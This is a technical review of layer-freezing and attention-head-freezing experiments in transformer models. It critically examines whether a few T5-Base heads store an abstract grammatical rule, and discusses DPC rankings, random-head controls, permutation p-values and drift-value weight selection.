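Most layer-freezing studies measure how much of a model can stay fixed without greatly reducing performance on a new task. These results don't by themselves show where skills are stored. A layer might need no training because it already does what the task requires, because the task doesn't use it, or because other layers can compensate.

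In an early example from 2019, Lee and colleagues froze the embeddings and first layers of BERT and RoBERTa and trained the rest. Training about a quarter of the layers was enough to reach 90% of the full score on most tasks. The exception was CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, on which the 12-layer BERT fell from 58.3 to 47.5 with nine layers frozen. This is weak evidence against the idea that the early layers hold grammar in a form ready for use.

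Recent work on decoder-only models often trains a single layer or a small group of layers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, on seven Qwen language models. They measured how much of the usual improvement each layer could produce by itself. If $s_0$ is the score before training, $s_{\text{full}}$ the score after training all layers and $s_\ell$ the score after training only layer $\ell$, the layer's contribution is

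$$c_\ell = \frac{s_\ell - s_0}{s_{\text{full}} - s_0}$$

A value of 1 means that training one layer matches training the full model. The best layers recovered most of the improvement from full training and sometimes exceeded it. They were concentrated in the middle of the stack, and the ranking of layers was similar across mathematics, coding and agentic tasks.

This seems to conflict with An and colleagues' finding that the middle layers were the best ones to freeze. But their T5 had already learned the rule from task A, while the Qwen models were still acquiring the improvement. A layer that is good to train when a model is learning a new skill could also be worth freezing once the model has learned it.

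Training only one layer shows more clearly where a skill is stored than freezing one layer does. Since no other weights change, the difference between the model before and after training must be entirely in that layer. But training any one of several layers can produce much of the same improvement, so the experiment shows where a skill can be stored, which may differ from where ordinary training would store it.

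Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found an advantage to training only middle layers. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose output is added to theirs. On school-level maths problems, the 7-billion-weight OLMo2 language model scored 28% with LoRA in every layer and 37.5% with LoRA only in the second of five segments of layers, counted from the input. (The paper calls this segment "upper-middle", which doesn't match its own numbering.) The 13-billion-weight version scored 27% with LoRA in every layer and 30% with LoRA in the best middle segments.

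Zhao and colleagues think that middle layers can absorb new information without losing what they already hold, while training the last layers overwrites older knowledge. If they are right, the gain from freezing the first and last layers need not mean that mathematical skill is stored there.

Their measurements suggest that forgetting explains little of the gain. In the 13-billion-weight model, perplexity on a set of instructions was 14.54 after training the middle segments and 14.70 after training all layers, a difference of about 1%. Perplexity on those instructions might miss damage to mathematical ability, but it gives no sign that freezing prevented a large, general loss of ability.

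Nor do the middle layers always come out best. Some of the exceptions are weak:

- Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, continued the pretraining of a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model on Chinese text. It scored 29.4% on a Chinese exam when they froze the later half of the layers, 26.6% when they trained everything and 25.4% when they froze the earlier half. They take the later layers to be where the model carries out tasks. But the exam has four options per question, so all three scores are close to guessing.
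- *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) describes training LLaMA2-7B without gradients, by making small changes to its weights and comparing the results. On a yes-or-no test about what pronouns refer to, training layer 1 gave 64.4%, compared with 45.2% for layer 15 and 53.8% for layer 30. A coin toss would give 50%, so this is more a failure of the other layers than a triumph for layer 1.

Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a stronger exception in robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, they studied models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Their main model has one 18-layer stack for images and language and another for actions. Training a single layer late in the action stack, around the 14th to 17th, worked as well as training all the layers in both stacks. Training only the attention part or only the feed-forward part of one layer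 could also be enough. The preference for attention in An and colleagues' experiment may therefore be specific to their task or to the two layers they examined.

Jia and colleagues also found that after they trained one action layer, later frozen layers shifted their attention away from the instructions and towards the actions.

Position may matter so much because of these effects on later layers. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) tests this idea with Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same stack of layers several times, and measures the model's "reach" in lines. When LoRA was active only in the last of four passes, placing it at layer 6 gave a reach of 21.6, while placing it at layer 20 gave 2.6, close to the frozen model's 2.5. When the LoRA at layer 20 was active in every pass, reach rose to at least 24, because its output could go through the middle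 layers again on the next pass. Layer 20 could therefore hold a useful change, but the change had little effect unless the right layers ran after it.

A layer can be necessary during training even if what it learns doesn't work in another model. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports that a period of next-word prediction improved a French model that normally learns by filling in missing words. Freezing the lowest eight layers during that period reduced the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 61.6% to 59.3%, while freezing the middle layers reduced it only to 61.2%. Yet copying the trained low layers into a model that had skipped next-word prediction made that model worse. What the low layers had learned was useful only together with the layers that had trained alongside them.

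## Ranking attention heads and freezing the top ones

The layer experiments pointed to the attention parts of T5-Base's last encoder layer and first decoder layer, which have 36 heads between them. They couldn't show whether all of these heads matter or only a few, or whether individual heads in other layers matter too. Freezing each of the model's 432 heads in turn would have taken about 7,300 GPU-hours, at 17 hours per run. An and colleagues instead ranked the heads using a measurement that needed less compute, then froze the top 36 together.

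### Scoring a head by removing it

The ranking uses a finished model, trained on task A and then fine-tuned on task B with nothing frozen. An and colleagues score each head in three steps:

1. Remove the head and measure how much the perplexity of the correct outputs rises on B's test examples, which are nested three to twelve deep.
2. Make the same measurement on B's fine-tuning examples, which are nested at most two deep.
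3. Subtract the rise on the fine-tuning examples from the rise on the test examples, and put the head back.

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $\theta_{-h}$ for the same weights without head $h$, and $D$ for a set of inputs $x$ with correct outputs $y$. The average rise in perplexity on $D$ is

$$\Delta_D(h) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \big[\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x;\, \theta_{-h}) - \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x;\, \theta)\big]$$

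and the head's score is the difference in perplexity changes, or DPC:

$$\mathrm{DPC}(h) = \Delta_{\text{test}}(h) - \Delta_{\text{fine-tuning}}(h)$$

The subtraction is there because some heads do work that every sentence in task B requires, such as turning "Emma" into EMMA. Removing such a head hurts the test examples badly, but not because they are deeply nested. Suppose, as an invented example, that the full model has an average perplexity of 1.30 on the test examples and 1.12 on the fine-tuning examples, and that removing two heads has these effects:

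| Invented head | Test perplexity without it | Rise | Fine-tuning perplexity without it | Rise | DPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.00 | 0.70 | 1.77 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Q | 1.70 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

DPC ranks Q ahead of P because Q matters almost exclusively for deep sentences, while P matters almost as much for shallow sentences as for deep ones. A ranking based only on the test examples would put P first, because the model relies more on P than on Q.

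Different ways of removing a head can produce completely different rankings. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing a head's contribution before the output matrix with zeroing numbers after that matrix has mixed all the heads in the layer. On a copying task, the effects of the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their five most important heads did not overlap. An and colleagues write that they pruned each head's "normalized" weight, presumably meaning they set its attention weights $a_{ij}$ to zero. That happens before the heads are mixed, so their ranking should avoid the second method's error.

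### What a high DPC picks out

B's fine-tuning examples are shallow, but they follow the same grammar as the test examples. A head that holds a basic part of the grammar, such as the order of a verb and its nouns, would be needed for both and could get a low DPC. A high DPC suggests that a head holds something needed only for deep sentences. That could be a rule for chaining many clauses together. It could also be a skill for keeping track of long texts, because the test outputs average about 77 words and symbols, while the fine-tuning outputs average only about 10.

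To separate depth from length, one could join short sentences into long ones without nesting them any deeper, as Wu and colleagues did on this benchmark. If removing a head hurts performance on the joined sentences as much as on the deeply nested ones, the head probably helps the model handle length.

The formula also averages raw perplexities, which have no upper limit. A head whose removal raises the perplexity of one sentence in a thousand from 1.3 to 400, and doesn't change the others, scores about the same as a head whose removal raises every sentence's perplexity by 0.4. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* uses log-probabilities, which give such outliers less influence.

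Most heads in T5-Base had a DPC near zero. An and colleagues report that only about a dozen of the 432 stood out, mainly in the last encoder layers and the first decoder layers. They conclude that a few middle-layer heads contain most of the abstract concept. The concept may be spread across more heads than this, because removing one head at a time misses heads that can compensate for each other.

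DPC also doesn't show that a head learned its role from task A. General pretraining might already have produced a head that tracks position in a long output, and the finished model might use it. Ranking the heads of a model trained on B alone would help check this, because a head that scores high in both models probably didn't learn its role from A.

### The freezing test

An and colleagues call the 36 heads with the highest DPC the abstract heads. That is about three times as many as clearly stood out, and they don't explain the number. The 36 heads hold about 7.1 million weights, or 3% of the model. For comparison, An and colleagues also froze 36 random heads. The scores are exact-match accuracy in percent on the nesting test:

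| Treatment of the heads | A, then B | C, then B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 92.8 | 13.9 |
| 36 abstract heads frozen | 96.6 | 14.4 |
| 36 random heads frozen | 92.9 | – |
| 36 abstract heads removed | 13.6 | – |

Freezing the abstract heads after task A raised accuracy by 3.8 points. The model got 38 more of the 1,002 test sentences right, which cut its errors by more than half. When random heads were frozen instead, it got one more sentence right. An and colleagues conclude that the abstract concept is modular, meaning that this small group of heads stores it and can be reused in a new task without more training.

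The random heads differ from the abstract heads in location as well as DPC. A random set of 36 would on average include only three heads from the two middle layers that helped when frozen whole, so the comparison doesn't show whether the ranking found particular heads or just found those layers again. Freezing all 36 attention heads in the two layers, or freezing random heads from the same layers as the abstract ones, would help show which. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* uses layer-matched controls when removing heads, along with 1,000 random draws, while An and colleagues report a single figure for random heads.

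### Is a gain of 3.8 points real?

The gain comes from one of the three word lists. It is unlikely to be an accident of which test sentences An and colleagues used, because with 1,002 sentences the standard error is about 0.8 points for the score of 92.8%, 0.6 points for 96.6%, and 1 point for the 3.8-point difference between them.

Variation between training runs is a bigger worry. The six main runs had a standard deviation of 8.5 points, and the best one reached 96.9% with nothing frozen, slightly above the frozen-head score.

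The random-head result suggests that this comparison is less noisy. The six main runs differed in their word lists and in their training on task A, while the freezing runs share a word list and perhaps the same task A model. If each score varied with a standard deviation of 8.5 points, two runs would land within 0.2 points of each other only about 1% of the time, yet the random-head score is 0.1 points from the baseline. That is only one close match, though, and the 3.8-point gain is convincing only if the noise is very low. If each score comes from a single run, the standard deviation between runs on this word list would have to be below about 1.3 points for the gain to exceed two standard errors. An and colleagues don't report that standard deviation.

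Paired runs would settle this. Both runs in a pair would start from the same task A model and use the same random seed, but the abstract heads would be frozen in only one. Aguilar used nine paired seeds to compare rules for choosing what to freeze in a language model, and every difference in the main comparison had a standard error below 1 percentage point. Nine pairs for T5-Base, three on each word list, would take about 300 GPU-hours of fine-tuning and testing, which is less than the sweep over 24 layers.

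The choice of checkpoint could also produce a gain, because An and colleagues used held-out scores to pick which of ten saved checkpoints to test. On COGS, the benchmark behind task B, held-out scores are a poor indicator of generalisation. *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize* (2021) reports that almost all models scored above 99% on the held-out set but between 10% and 70% on the generalisation tests. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) found that reconsidering when to stop training was one of the changes that greatly improved ordinary transformers on COGS.

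Freezing 36 heads might change which checkpoint gets tested, for instance by making the held-out score peak 10,000 steps later. The test score could then rise because of the extra training, even if freezing the heads protected nothing. Comparing the frozen and unfrozen runs at all ten checkpoints would rule this out.

### Ranking and testing on the same sentences

An and colleagues ranked the heads on B's test set and then scored the freezing experiment on the same set. The abstract heads could therefore have an advantage over the random ones on those sentences.

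This advantage is probably small. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* ranked all 144 heads of a model on two separate sets of examples, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.974. The task was simpler than An and colleagues' grammar, but a dozen heads that clearly stand out on 1,002 sentences would probably stand out on another 1,002.

A more important problem is that computing the ranking requires deeply nested sentences with correct outputs, which B's training examples don't include. Anyone who has such sentences could train on them directly, which gave T5-Base 95.7% in An and colleagues' experiments. So the 3.8 points are not a fair measure of how much freezing would help in practice. Using deeply nested sentences is legitimate for finding where a rule is stored, but the ranking and the final test should use different ones.

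Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, show how to choose heads separately from measuring their effect. They studied unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name, "John", and Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that caused this mistake. They screened every head on one set of prompts, ranked the remaining heads on another, and fixed the list before measuring the effect of the listed heads. For that measurement, they used prompts with names and sentence templates that they had not used to choose the heads.

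The same separation would be easy for T5-Base, because a grammar can generate as many new sentences as the experiment needs. An even better test would rank the heads on deep nesting and then measure how freezing them affects the score on modified subjects, such as "the baby on a tray". After training on A and then B, T5-Base averages only 55.6% on modified subjects, so freezing has far more room to help. Freezing the abstract heads should raise this score too if they hold a general grammar, but it probably won't if they only keep long chains of clauses in order.

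### Removing a head and freezing it are different tests

DPC measures what the model loses without a head at the end of fine-tuning, but freezing keeps the head as it was at the start. A head might have taken on its role during fine-tuning, so freezing it could prevent the change that gave it a high DPC.

Heads can change roles during training. In a fully trained model with 160 million weights, Dahiya and Blondin identified the head that did most to suppress the repeated name. At an early checkpoint, the same head gave less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention. But weights change much more early in pretraining than in fine-tuning at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, so T5-Base's heads may have kept their roles.

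An and colleagues could avoid this problem by ranking the heads before fine-tuning on B. Task A contains both shallow and deep sentences, so they could compute DPC on A alone by subtracting the rise in perplexity on its shallow sentences from the rise on its deep ones. They would also not need B's test set.

Some evidence suggests that a ranking based on removal is a poor guide to what to freeze. Aguilar ranked the units of an image-recognition network by an estimate of how much removing each would reduce performance, froze the top 70% and trained the network on a new task. When Aguilar also cut the connections from trainable units into the frozen ones, the frozen units preserved much more of the old ability than a random selection did. When those connections were left in place, they preserved less than a random selection. In a language model, where the residual stream keeps such connections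 open, freezing the top 40% of feed-forward units by this ranking was not clearly better than freezing random ones.

Those experiments differ from An and colleagues' in three ways. They ranked units by the size of their contribution rather than their effect on perplexity, the units weren't attention heads, and they measured performance on the old task. Still, freezing a component may not help even if removing it does harm, because changes elsewhere in the model may alter its inputs. If the gain for T5-Base is real, the abstract heads must have stayed useful despite such changes.

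### The removal and contrast results

Removing the abstract heads lowers the score from 92.8% to 13.6%, a drop too large to be plausibly explained by noise. The model therefore needs at least some of these heads to handle deeply nested sentences. But An and colleagues report no score for removing 36 random heads, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to the abstract ones.

Masking even randomly chosen heads can make a model much less accurate. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that masking 50 random heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its average on a multilingual maths test from 60.7% to 42.0%. Masking 50 heads chosen for their role in retrieving information lowered it to 13.1%. The chosen heads mattered more, but without the random comparison, one would have attributed the whole drop to the loss of their retrieval role.

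Exact-match accuracy also magnifies small errors in long outputs. A model with an independent 97.4% chance of getting each word or symbol right would write only about 13% of the test outputs perfectly. Removal might therefore have made the model slightly unreliable at every step without erasing a rule. The score on shallow sentences would help distinguish these cases, since a model that had lost only the rule for deep nesting should still handle shallow sentences well.

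An and colleagues also don't specify whether they removed the heads before or after fine-tuning on B. If they removed them afterwards, the result shows that the finished model relies on the heads. If they removed them beforehand, it shows the stronger result that 100,000 steps of fine-tuning couldn't make up for their absence.

The contrast result has the opposite problem, because it leaves little room for freezing to have an effect. After task C, the model scored 13.9% with nothing frozen and 14.4% with the abstract heads frozen, a gain of five sentences. An and colleagues take the lack of improvement as a sign that freezing helps only when the heads hold the right rule. But as in the layer experiments, a model that can't handle deep nesting would probably gain little from freezing, no matter why freezing helps elsewhere.

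The partly altered versions of task A would make better contrasts. For example, after training on the version with nested inputs, T5-Base got about half of the nesting test right, so a general benefit from freezing could show up as a higher score.

### Leaving the heads alone and moving the rule

If the gain survived all these checks, it would show that the model does better on B when the 36 heads keep the values they had after task A. It would not show that the heads contain the whole rule. The other 97% of the weights also came from task A, and they could have retained what they learned there even though they weren't frozen. The heads might hold one part of a procedure whose other parts survive ordinary fine-tuning well enough without being frozen.

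Showing that the heads contain the rule would take two further experiments. The first would reset the 36 heads to their values from before task A and leave everything else unchanged, which should remove the model's ability to handle deep nesting. The second would keep the task A values in only the 36 heads, and the model should still be able to handle deep nesting.

No one seems to have published a replication of the head-freezing test, although An and colleagues released their code and data. The closest later work is *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They ranked heads by the size of their gradients, which indicates how quickly training them would improve the score. They then trained the top half of the heads on one task and the bottom half on a second, leaving the top half unchanged during the second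 task.

This protected the first task. When they trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights first on coding and then on following instructions, its coding score fell by 0.7 points during the second stage, compared with 10.3 points when all the attention weights were trainable in both stages. But the model learned the second task less well, reaching 53.1% instead of 62.2%. An and colleagues saw the second task improve, perhaps because their two tasks share a rule, whereas coding and instruction-following mostly don't.

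Shi and colleagues also ran a version of the reset experiment. After training the same model on maths and then on instructions, they returned the maths heads to their original values. The maths score fell by 17.4 points, about as much as training had added, while the instruction score rose by 0.8. The learned maths ability had to be in those heads, because no other weights had changed during the maths stage. In T5-Base, however, every weight could change during task A, so resetting the abstract heads would test where ordinary training had put the rule.

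They also found that their gradient rankings for maths, coding and instructions were very similar, which they attribute to a hierarchy of heads that tasks share. DPC's subtraction should remove some of this general importance, but An and colleagues ranked heads only for the nesting test. Their ranking could be checked by also ranking heads for the logic tasks. If the same heads came out on top, they would probably be generally useful heads and not the store of a particular grammar.

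*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a few heads are enough. Its models trained first on abstract, rule-generated data and then on another task. Transferring only the three heads with the most sharply focused attention worked as well as transferring all the attention weights, and sometimes better. Transferring the three heads with the most diffuse attention scored about the same as transferring none. These results cover ten random seeds, and the paper selected heads by how focused their attention was, not by their effect on test examples. The selection did use the models after fine-tuning, so it shares DPC's timing problem. But the results show that a few heads can transfer the benefit of earlier abstract training to a new task, which An and colleagues' freezing experiment could not show for T5-Base.

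## Freezing random heads and random weights as a control

Freezing any part of a model limits how far fine-tuning can change it, and that alone might raise a score, because the model might overfit less or keep a little more of what it learned before. To check for this, researchers freeze the same number of randomly chosen heads. An and colleagues ran this control once, and T5-Base's score rose by 0.1 points, compared with 3.8 points when they froze the abstract heads. Both sets contained the same number of weights, since all heads in T5-Base are the same size. Any side effects of the freezing code, such as weight decay shrinking the masked weights, were probably similar for both.

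The comparison is therefore evidence against explanations that depend only on how many weights stay fixed. But the two sets could differ in other ways that matter, and a single random set isn't enough to measure how much random sets differ from each other.

### How many random sets a test needs

A random set of 36 heads can include some of the abstract ones. Each of the 432 heads has a 1 in 12 chance of ending up in the set, so the expected number of abstract heads in it is

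$$36 \times \frac{36}{432} = 3$$

About 98% of random sets contain between zero and six abstract heads. If all the abstract heads contributed equally to the 3.8-point gain, three of them would add about 0.3 points. This overlap makes the abstract heads' advantage over random heads look slightly smaller than it is. Researchers can avoid the overlap by drawing the random sets only from the other 396 heads.

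A bigger problem is that there are more than $10^{52}$ possible sets of 36 heads, and An and colleagues tested one. Suppose a researcher tests $N$ random sets, and $b$ of them score at least as high as the chosen set. The p-value, which is the probability of the chosen set ranking this high by luck, is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

If the chosen set is no better than a random one, its score is equally likely to take any place among the $N+1$ scores. It comes first with probability $1/(N+1)$, and no p-value can be smaller than that:

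| Random sets | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

With only one random set, the abstract heads would outscore it half the time even if freezing had no effect. The size of the gap is informative only if we know how much scores vary between random sets.

Using $b/N$ instead would give a p-value of zero whenever no random set matches the chosen one. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that with 1,000 random draws for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives conditions under which $(b+1)/(N+1)$ is exact, including that the draws all differ from each other and from the original. The formula also assumes that the set was not chosen using the sentences it is tested on, which is another reason to rank heads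 on one set of sentences and compare scores on another.

Testing several chosen sets requires more random sets than testing one, because the p-values must be corrected for the number of tests. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked the heads of a vision-language model in 12 different ways and compared the top 100 heads from each ranking with 20 random sets. The smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048, which is too large to remain significant after correction for 12 tests. For two of the rankings, they drew 250 random sets, which lowered the minimum to 0.004, or 0.048 after the correction. Testing 24 chosen sets in T5-Base under the same correction would require at least 479 random sets. At 17 GPU-hours per run, that would take more than 8,000 GPU-hours.

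The effect of a random set of heads can vary a lot from one draw to another. Kadir and Sonntag forced heads to attend either to the part of an image with the right answer or to a part with a wrong one, then compared the probability of the right answer in the two cases. For single random sets from the same layers as the chosen heads, the difference ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. *Inherited Heads* (2026) reports a similar steering experiment on audio models. Accuracy ranged from 0.008 to 0.650 across five random sets of 29 heads in one model, but only from 0.133 to 0.158 across five sets of 34 heads in another. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated a random control with eight more seeds, and how much the seed mattered again depended on the model. In OLMo 1B the standard deviation was only 0.40 percentage points, so the original single draw was representative. In Pythia 1B, an apparent effect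 of removing random heads came mostly from the choice of seed.

All three studies altered heads in finished models, so they don't show how much scores vary with the choice of random heads to freeze in T5-Base, but they give reason not to assume the variation is small. Using more test sentences wouldn't settle this. *Inherited Heads* points out that resampling the test items measures how the score would change with other items, while the main uncertainty is about which heads went into the control.

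A p-value based on ranks also doesn't show by how much the chosen heads outscored the controls. Dahiya and Blondin compared their chosen heads with 200 control sets in each of two models. No control matched the chosen heads on the main measure in either model, so both p-values were 0.005. In one model, the chosen heads had an effect of 1.092 and the best control had 0.056. In the other, the effects were 0.319 and 0.316. Studies should therefore report the spread of the random scores alongside the p-value.

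### Matching the layer and the type of attention

T5-Base has 36 attention sub-layers, so a random set of 36 heads averages one per sub-layer, but the abstract heads cluster in the last encoder layers and the first decoder layers. Freezing them could work better than freezing random heads because of their location, even if they don't store the rule.

Depth affects how much a frozen head's inputs can change. A head in the first encoder layer receives inputs that depend only on the token embeddings, while eleven trainable layers can change the inputs to a head in the last encoder layer. Depth also determines which parts of the model a head can affect, and heads in the last encoder layer can affect the whole decoder through cross-attention.

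The type of attention matters for similar reasons, since self-attention and cross-attention heads in the same decoder layer receive different inputs. Random sets should therefore match the chosen set in the number of heads from each sub-layer, not just each layer.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) matched its random sets of heads to the chosen set by layer. If the chosen set had two heads from layer 10 and one each from layers 15 and 19, so did every random set. The study drew 120 such sets per seed, so its smallest possible p-value was about 0.008.

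Matching gets harder when the chosen heads make up most of a layer. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning models, the largest chosen set included more than half the heads in some late layers. For those layers, the control used the lowest-scoring heads, which overlapped partly with the chosen set. If 60% of a layer's heads are chosen, the lowest-scoring 60% must include a third of the chosen heads.

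T5-Base could have the same problem, since its sub-layers have only 12 heads each. If the 36 abstract heads were six heads from each of six sub-layers, only one matched set would avoid them all, and the p-value could never fall below 0.5. If they were instead three heads from each of 12 sub-layers, there would be 84 ways to pick the control heads in each sub-layer, and 84^12 (about 10^23) matched sets.

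Researchers can also match other properties. Dahiya and Blondin paired each chosen head with heads from the same layer that were similar on six measurements, such as how strongly they attended to each name and how large their outputs were. Judging by Aguilar's experiments, the most important property to match in a freezing experiment may be how much damage fine-tuning would do through each head if that head were not frozen.

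### Random and selected weights in Aguilar's experiments

Aguilar trained Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, on 150 invented facts in four wordings each to see how much of the model's earlier ability would remain. Old-task accuracy is the model's lowest score across three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 0.25. New-task accuracy is the share of the invented facts for which the model ranks the right answer above nine wrong ones.

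In a second experiment, DINOv3, a vision transformer, learned to recognise objects from point clouds (sets of points on an object's surface). The old task was recognising ordinary images. Both experiments used learning rates high enough to cause a lot of forgetting.

| Frozen during fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B, old tasks | Qwen3-1.7B, new facts | DINOv3, images | DINOv3, point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
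| (Before fine-tuning) | 0.577 | – | 0.728 | – |
| Nothing | 0.263 | 0.988 | 0.025 | 0.871 |
| All attention | 0.356 | 0.990 | 0.097 | 0.887 |
| All attention and a random 35.2% of feed-forward weights | 0.426 | 0.994 | 0.187 | 0.888 |
| All attention and a selected 35.2% of feed-forward weights | 0.502 | 0.990 | 0.440 | 0.882 |

In Qwen3-1.7B, freezing the selected feed-forward weights added 0.146 to what freezing attention had achieved. Freezing random ones added 0.070, so nearly half of that gain did not depend on the selection. In DINOv3, random freezing gave about a quarter of the benefit. The selected weights gave a larger benefit than random ones in all nine paired seeds in both models, and the standard errors of the difference were below 0.01.

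The random control also showed that some selection rules didn't work. Aguilar chose what to freeze using RIA, a published score for deciding which weights to keep when shrinking a model, and got an old-task accuracy of 0.429. Without the control, this would have looked like an improvement of 0.073 due to RIA.

For language models, Aguilar found a rough rule for how much random freezing helps. Let $L$ be the old-task accuracy that the model still loses with attention frozen, and $f$ the fraction of feed-forward weights that a researcher also freezes. Then

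$$\text{gain from random weights} \approx fL, \qquad \text{extra gain from selected weights} \approx 0.32\,L$$

where the second formula is for $f \approx 0.35$. In Qwen3-1.7B, $L$ is 0.577 − 0.356 = 0.221, so the predicted gains are 0.078 and 0.071. The measured ones were 0.070 and 0.076. The rule does less well outside language. In DINOv3 it would predict a gain of 0.222 from random weights, but the measured gain was 0.090.

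If the first formula held for T5-Base, freezing An and colleagues' random heads should have had almost no effect. The 36 heads hold about 3% of the model's weights, and the model scored 7.2 points below perfect on the word list they used. Even if forgetting caused that whole shortfall, freezing a random 3% of the weights would recover only about 0.2 points, or two test sentences. Freezing their random set gained one sentence. The control was therefore too small to detect a general benefit from limiting change. But if such a benefit depends on the number of frozen weights, it would also be far too small to explain 3.8 points.

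Freezing larger random sets would test more directly for a general benefit of freezing. When Aguilar froze a random 20%, 35.2% and 50% of the feed-forward weights in Qwen3-1.7B, old-task accuracy rose from 0.388 to 0.423 to 0.471. In T5-Base, one could freeze 36, 108 and 216 random heads and check whether the score on B also rises.

### Preventing damage without knowing what a weight stores

Aguilar selected weights using a score called drift-value, which estimates how much a change to each weight would disturb the output of its sub-layer. Consider a matrix $W$ that turns an input $x$ into $y = Wx$. Changing the single weight $W_{ij}$ by $\delta$ changes $y_i$ by $\delta x_j$. If fine-tuning changes all weights by about the same amount, in independent directions, the expected squared disturbance is a sum with one term per weight. Each term is proportional to

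$$\pi_{ij} = r_i^2 \; \mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$ is the average squared input on some sample text and $r_i$ measures how strongly $y_i$ affects what the sub-layer adds to the residual stream. Aguilar froze the weights with the highest values.

The formula doesn't use the old tasks or the weight's current value. In one comparison, old-task accuracy was 0.503 when Aguilar computed the formula from random tokens and 0.500 when it was computed from ordinary text. So a set of weights can beat a random set by a wide margin even if it wasn't chosen for storing the old abilities. The selected weights had a high potential to do damage. The top 35.2% accounted for roughly 90% of the total drift-value, while a random 35.2% would account for about 35%.

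A random set of equal size thus controls for the number of frozen weights but not for how much disturbance freezing prevents. The same could be true of the abstract heads, because a head gets a high DPC only if the model's output on deep sentences depends strongly on it. Small changes to that head during fine-tuning might therefore do more harm than similar changes to a typical head. Freezing it could then raise the score even if the rule is spread over the whole model.

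One could control for this by choosing random sets that match the abstract heads in how much fine-tuning changes their output, as well as in sub-layer. To measure that change, one could fine-tune on B as usual, then run each head on the same inputs with its old and new weights and compare the outputs. If freezing the abstract heads still gave better results than freezing the matched random sets, the case that the abstract heads hold something specific would be much stronger.

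Of Aguilar's experiments, the one most like An and colleagues' compared freezing selected attention heads with freezing random ones. It froze half of the head groups in each layer of Qwen3-1.7B, along with 40% of the feed-forward units. The selected groups were those with the largest product of attention and output size. They did no better than random groups, with a difference in old-task accuracy of −0.003 (standard error 0.012). Freezing a random half of the groups gave about half the benefit of freezing all of them, as one would expect if the groups were interchangeable.

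Aguilar's explanation is that attention heads differ much less in drift-value than individual feed-forward weights do. The top half of the groups held only 61% of the total, so even an ideal selection might have added less than 0.02. Aguilar's result shows that heads with a large general influence aren't necessarily better to freeze than random ones. It doesn't contradict An and colleagues' result, because their ranking looked for heads with a particular role.

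### Frozen weights with changing inputs

In a model like Qwen3, the input to a frozen feed-forward unit in layer $\ell$, before rescaling, is

$$h = e + \sum_{k<\ell} (A_k + M_k) + A_\ell$$

where $e$ is the token's embedding and $A_k$ and $M_k$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward sub-layers of layer $k$. Every term in this sum can change during fine-tuning.

Aguilar measured what changes the inputs to frozen feed-forward units when only some of the units are frozen. Attention accounted for about 49% of the change, trainable feed-forward units for 27%, and other frozen units for 24%. The frozen units contributed because their outputs changed with their inputs, even though their weights stayed the same. Freezing attention as well reduced the loss of old-task accuracy by 57% or 68%, depending on the number format.

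The image-recognition test in which Aguilar ranked units by the estimated cost of removing them shows how much this matters. The network, VGG-8, has no residual stream, so Aguilar could isolate the frozen units by cutting the connections from trainable ones. The old task was to recognise 20 kinds of object, and the new one was to read house-number digits. Old-task accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 transfers, was:

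| Units frozen | Connections into frozen units | Random units | Selected units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Left in place | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| 40% | Cut | 5.0 | 18.5 |
| 70% | Left in place | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 70% | Cut | 8.7 | 57.3 |

Guessing would give 5%, and accuracy on the digits was 81–82% in every case. The selected units beat random ones only when they were isolated. (Freezing nothing and using a learning rate 20 times lower preserved 32.6%, more than most of these combinations.)

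This result shows the risk of reading too much into a failed freezing experiment. The network kept 57.3% accuracy when nothing could disturb the selected 70% of units, so those units clearly held much of the old ability. A researcher who had run only the version with the connections in place would naturally have concluded that they stored nothing special.

The residual stream allows such connections, so a null result for T5-Base's abstract heads would have meant little. But An and colleagues used a much lower learning rate than Aguilar, so the inputs may have stayed similar enough for the heads' old weights to remain useful.

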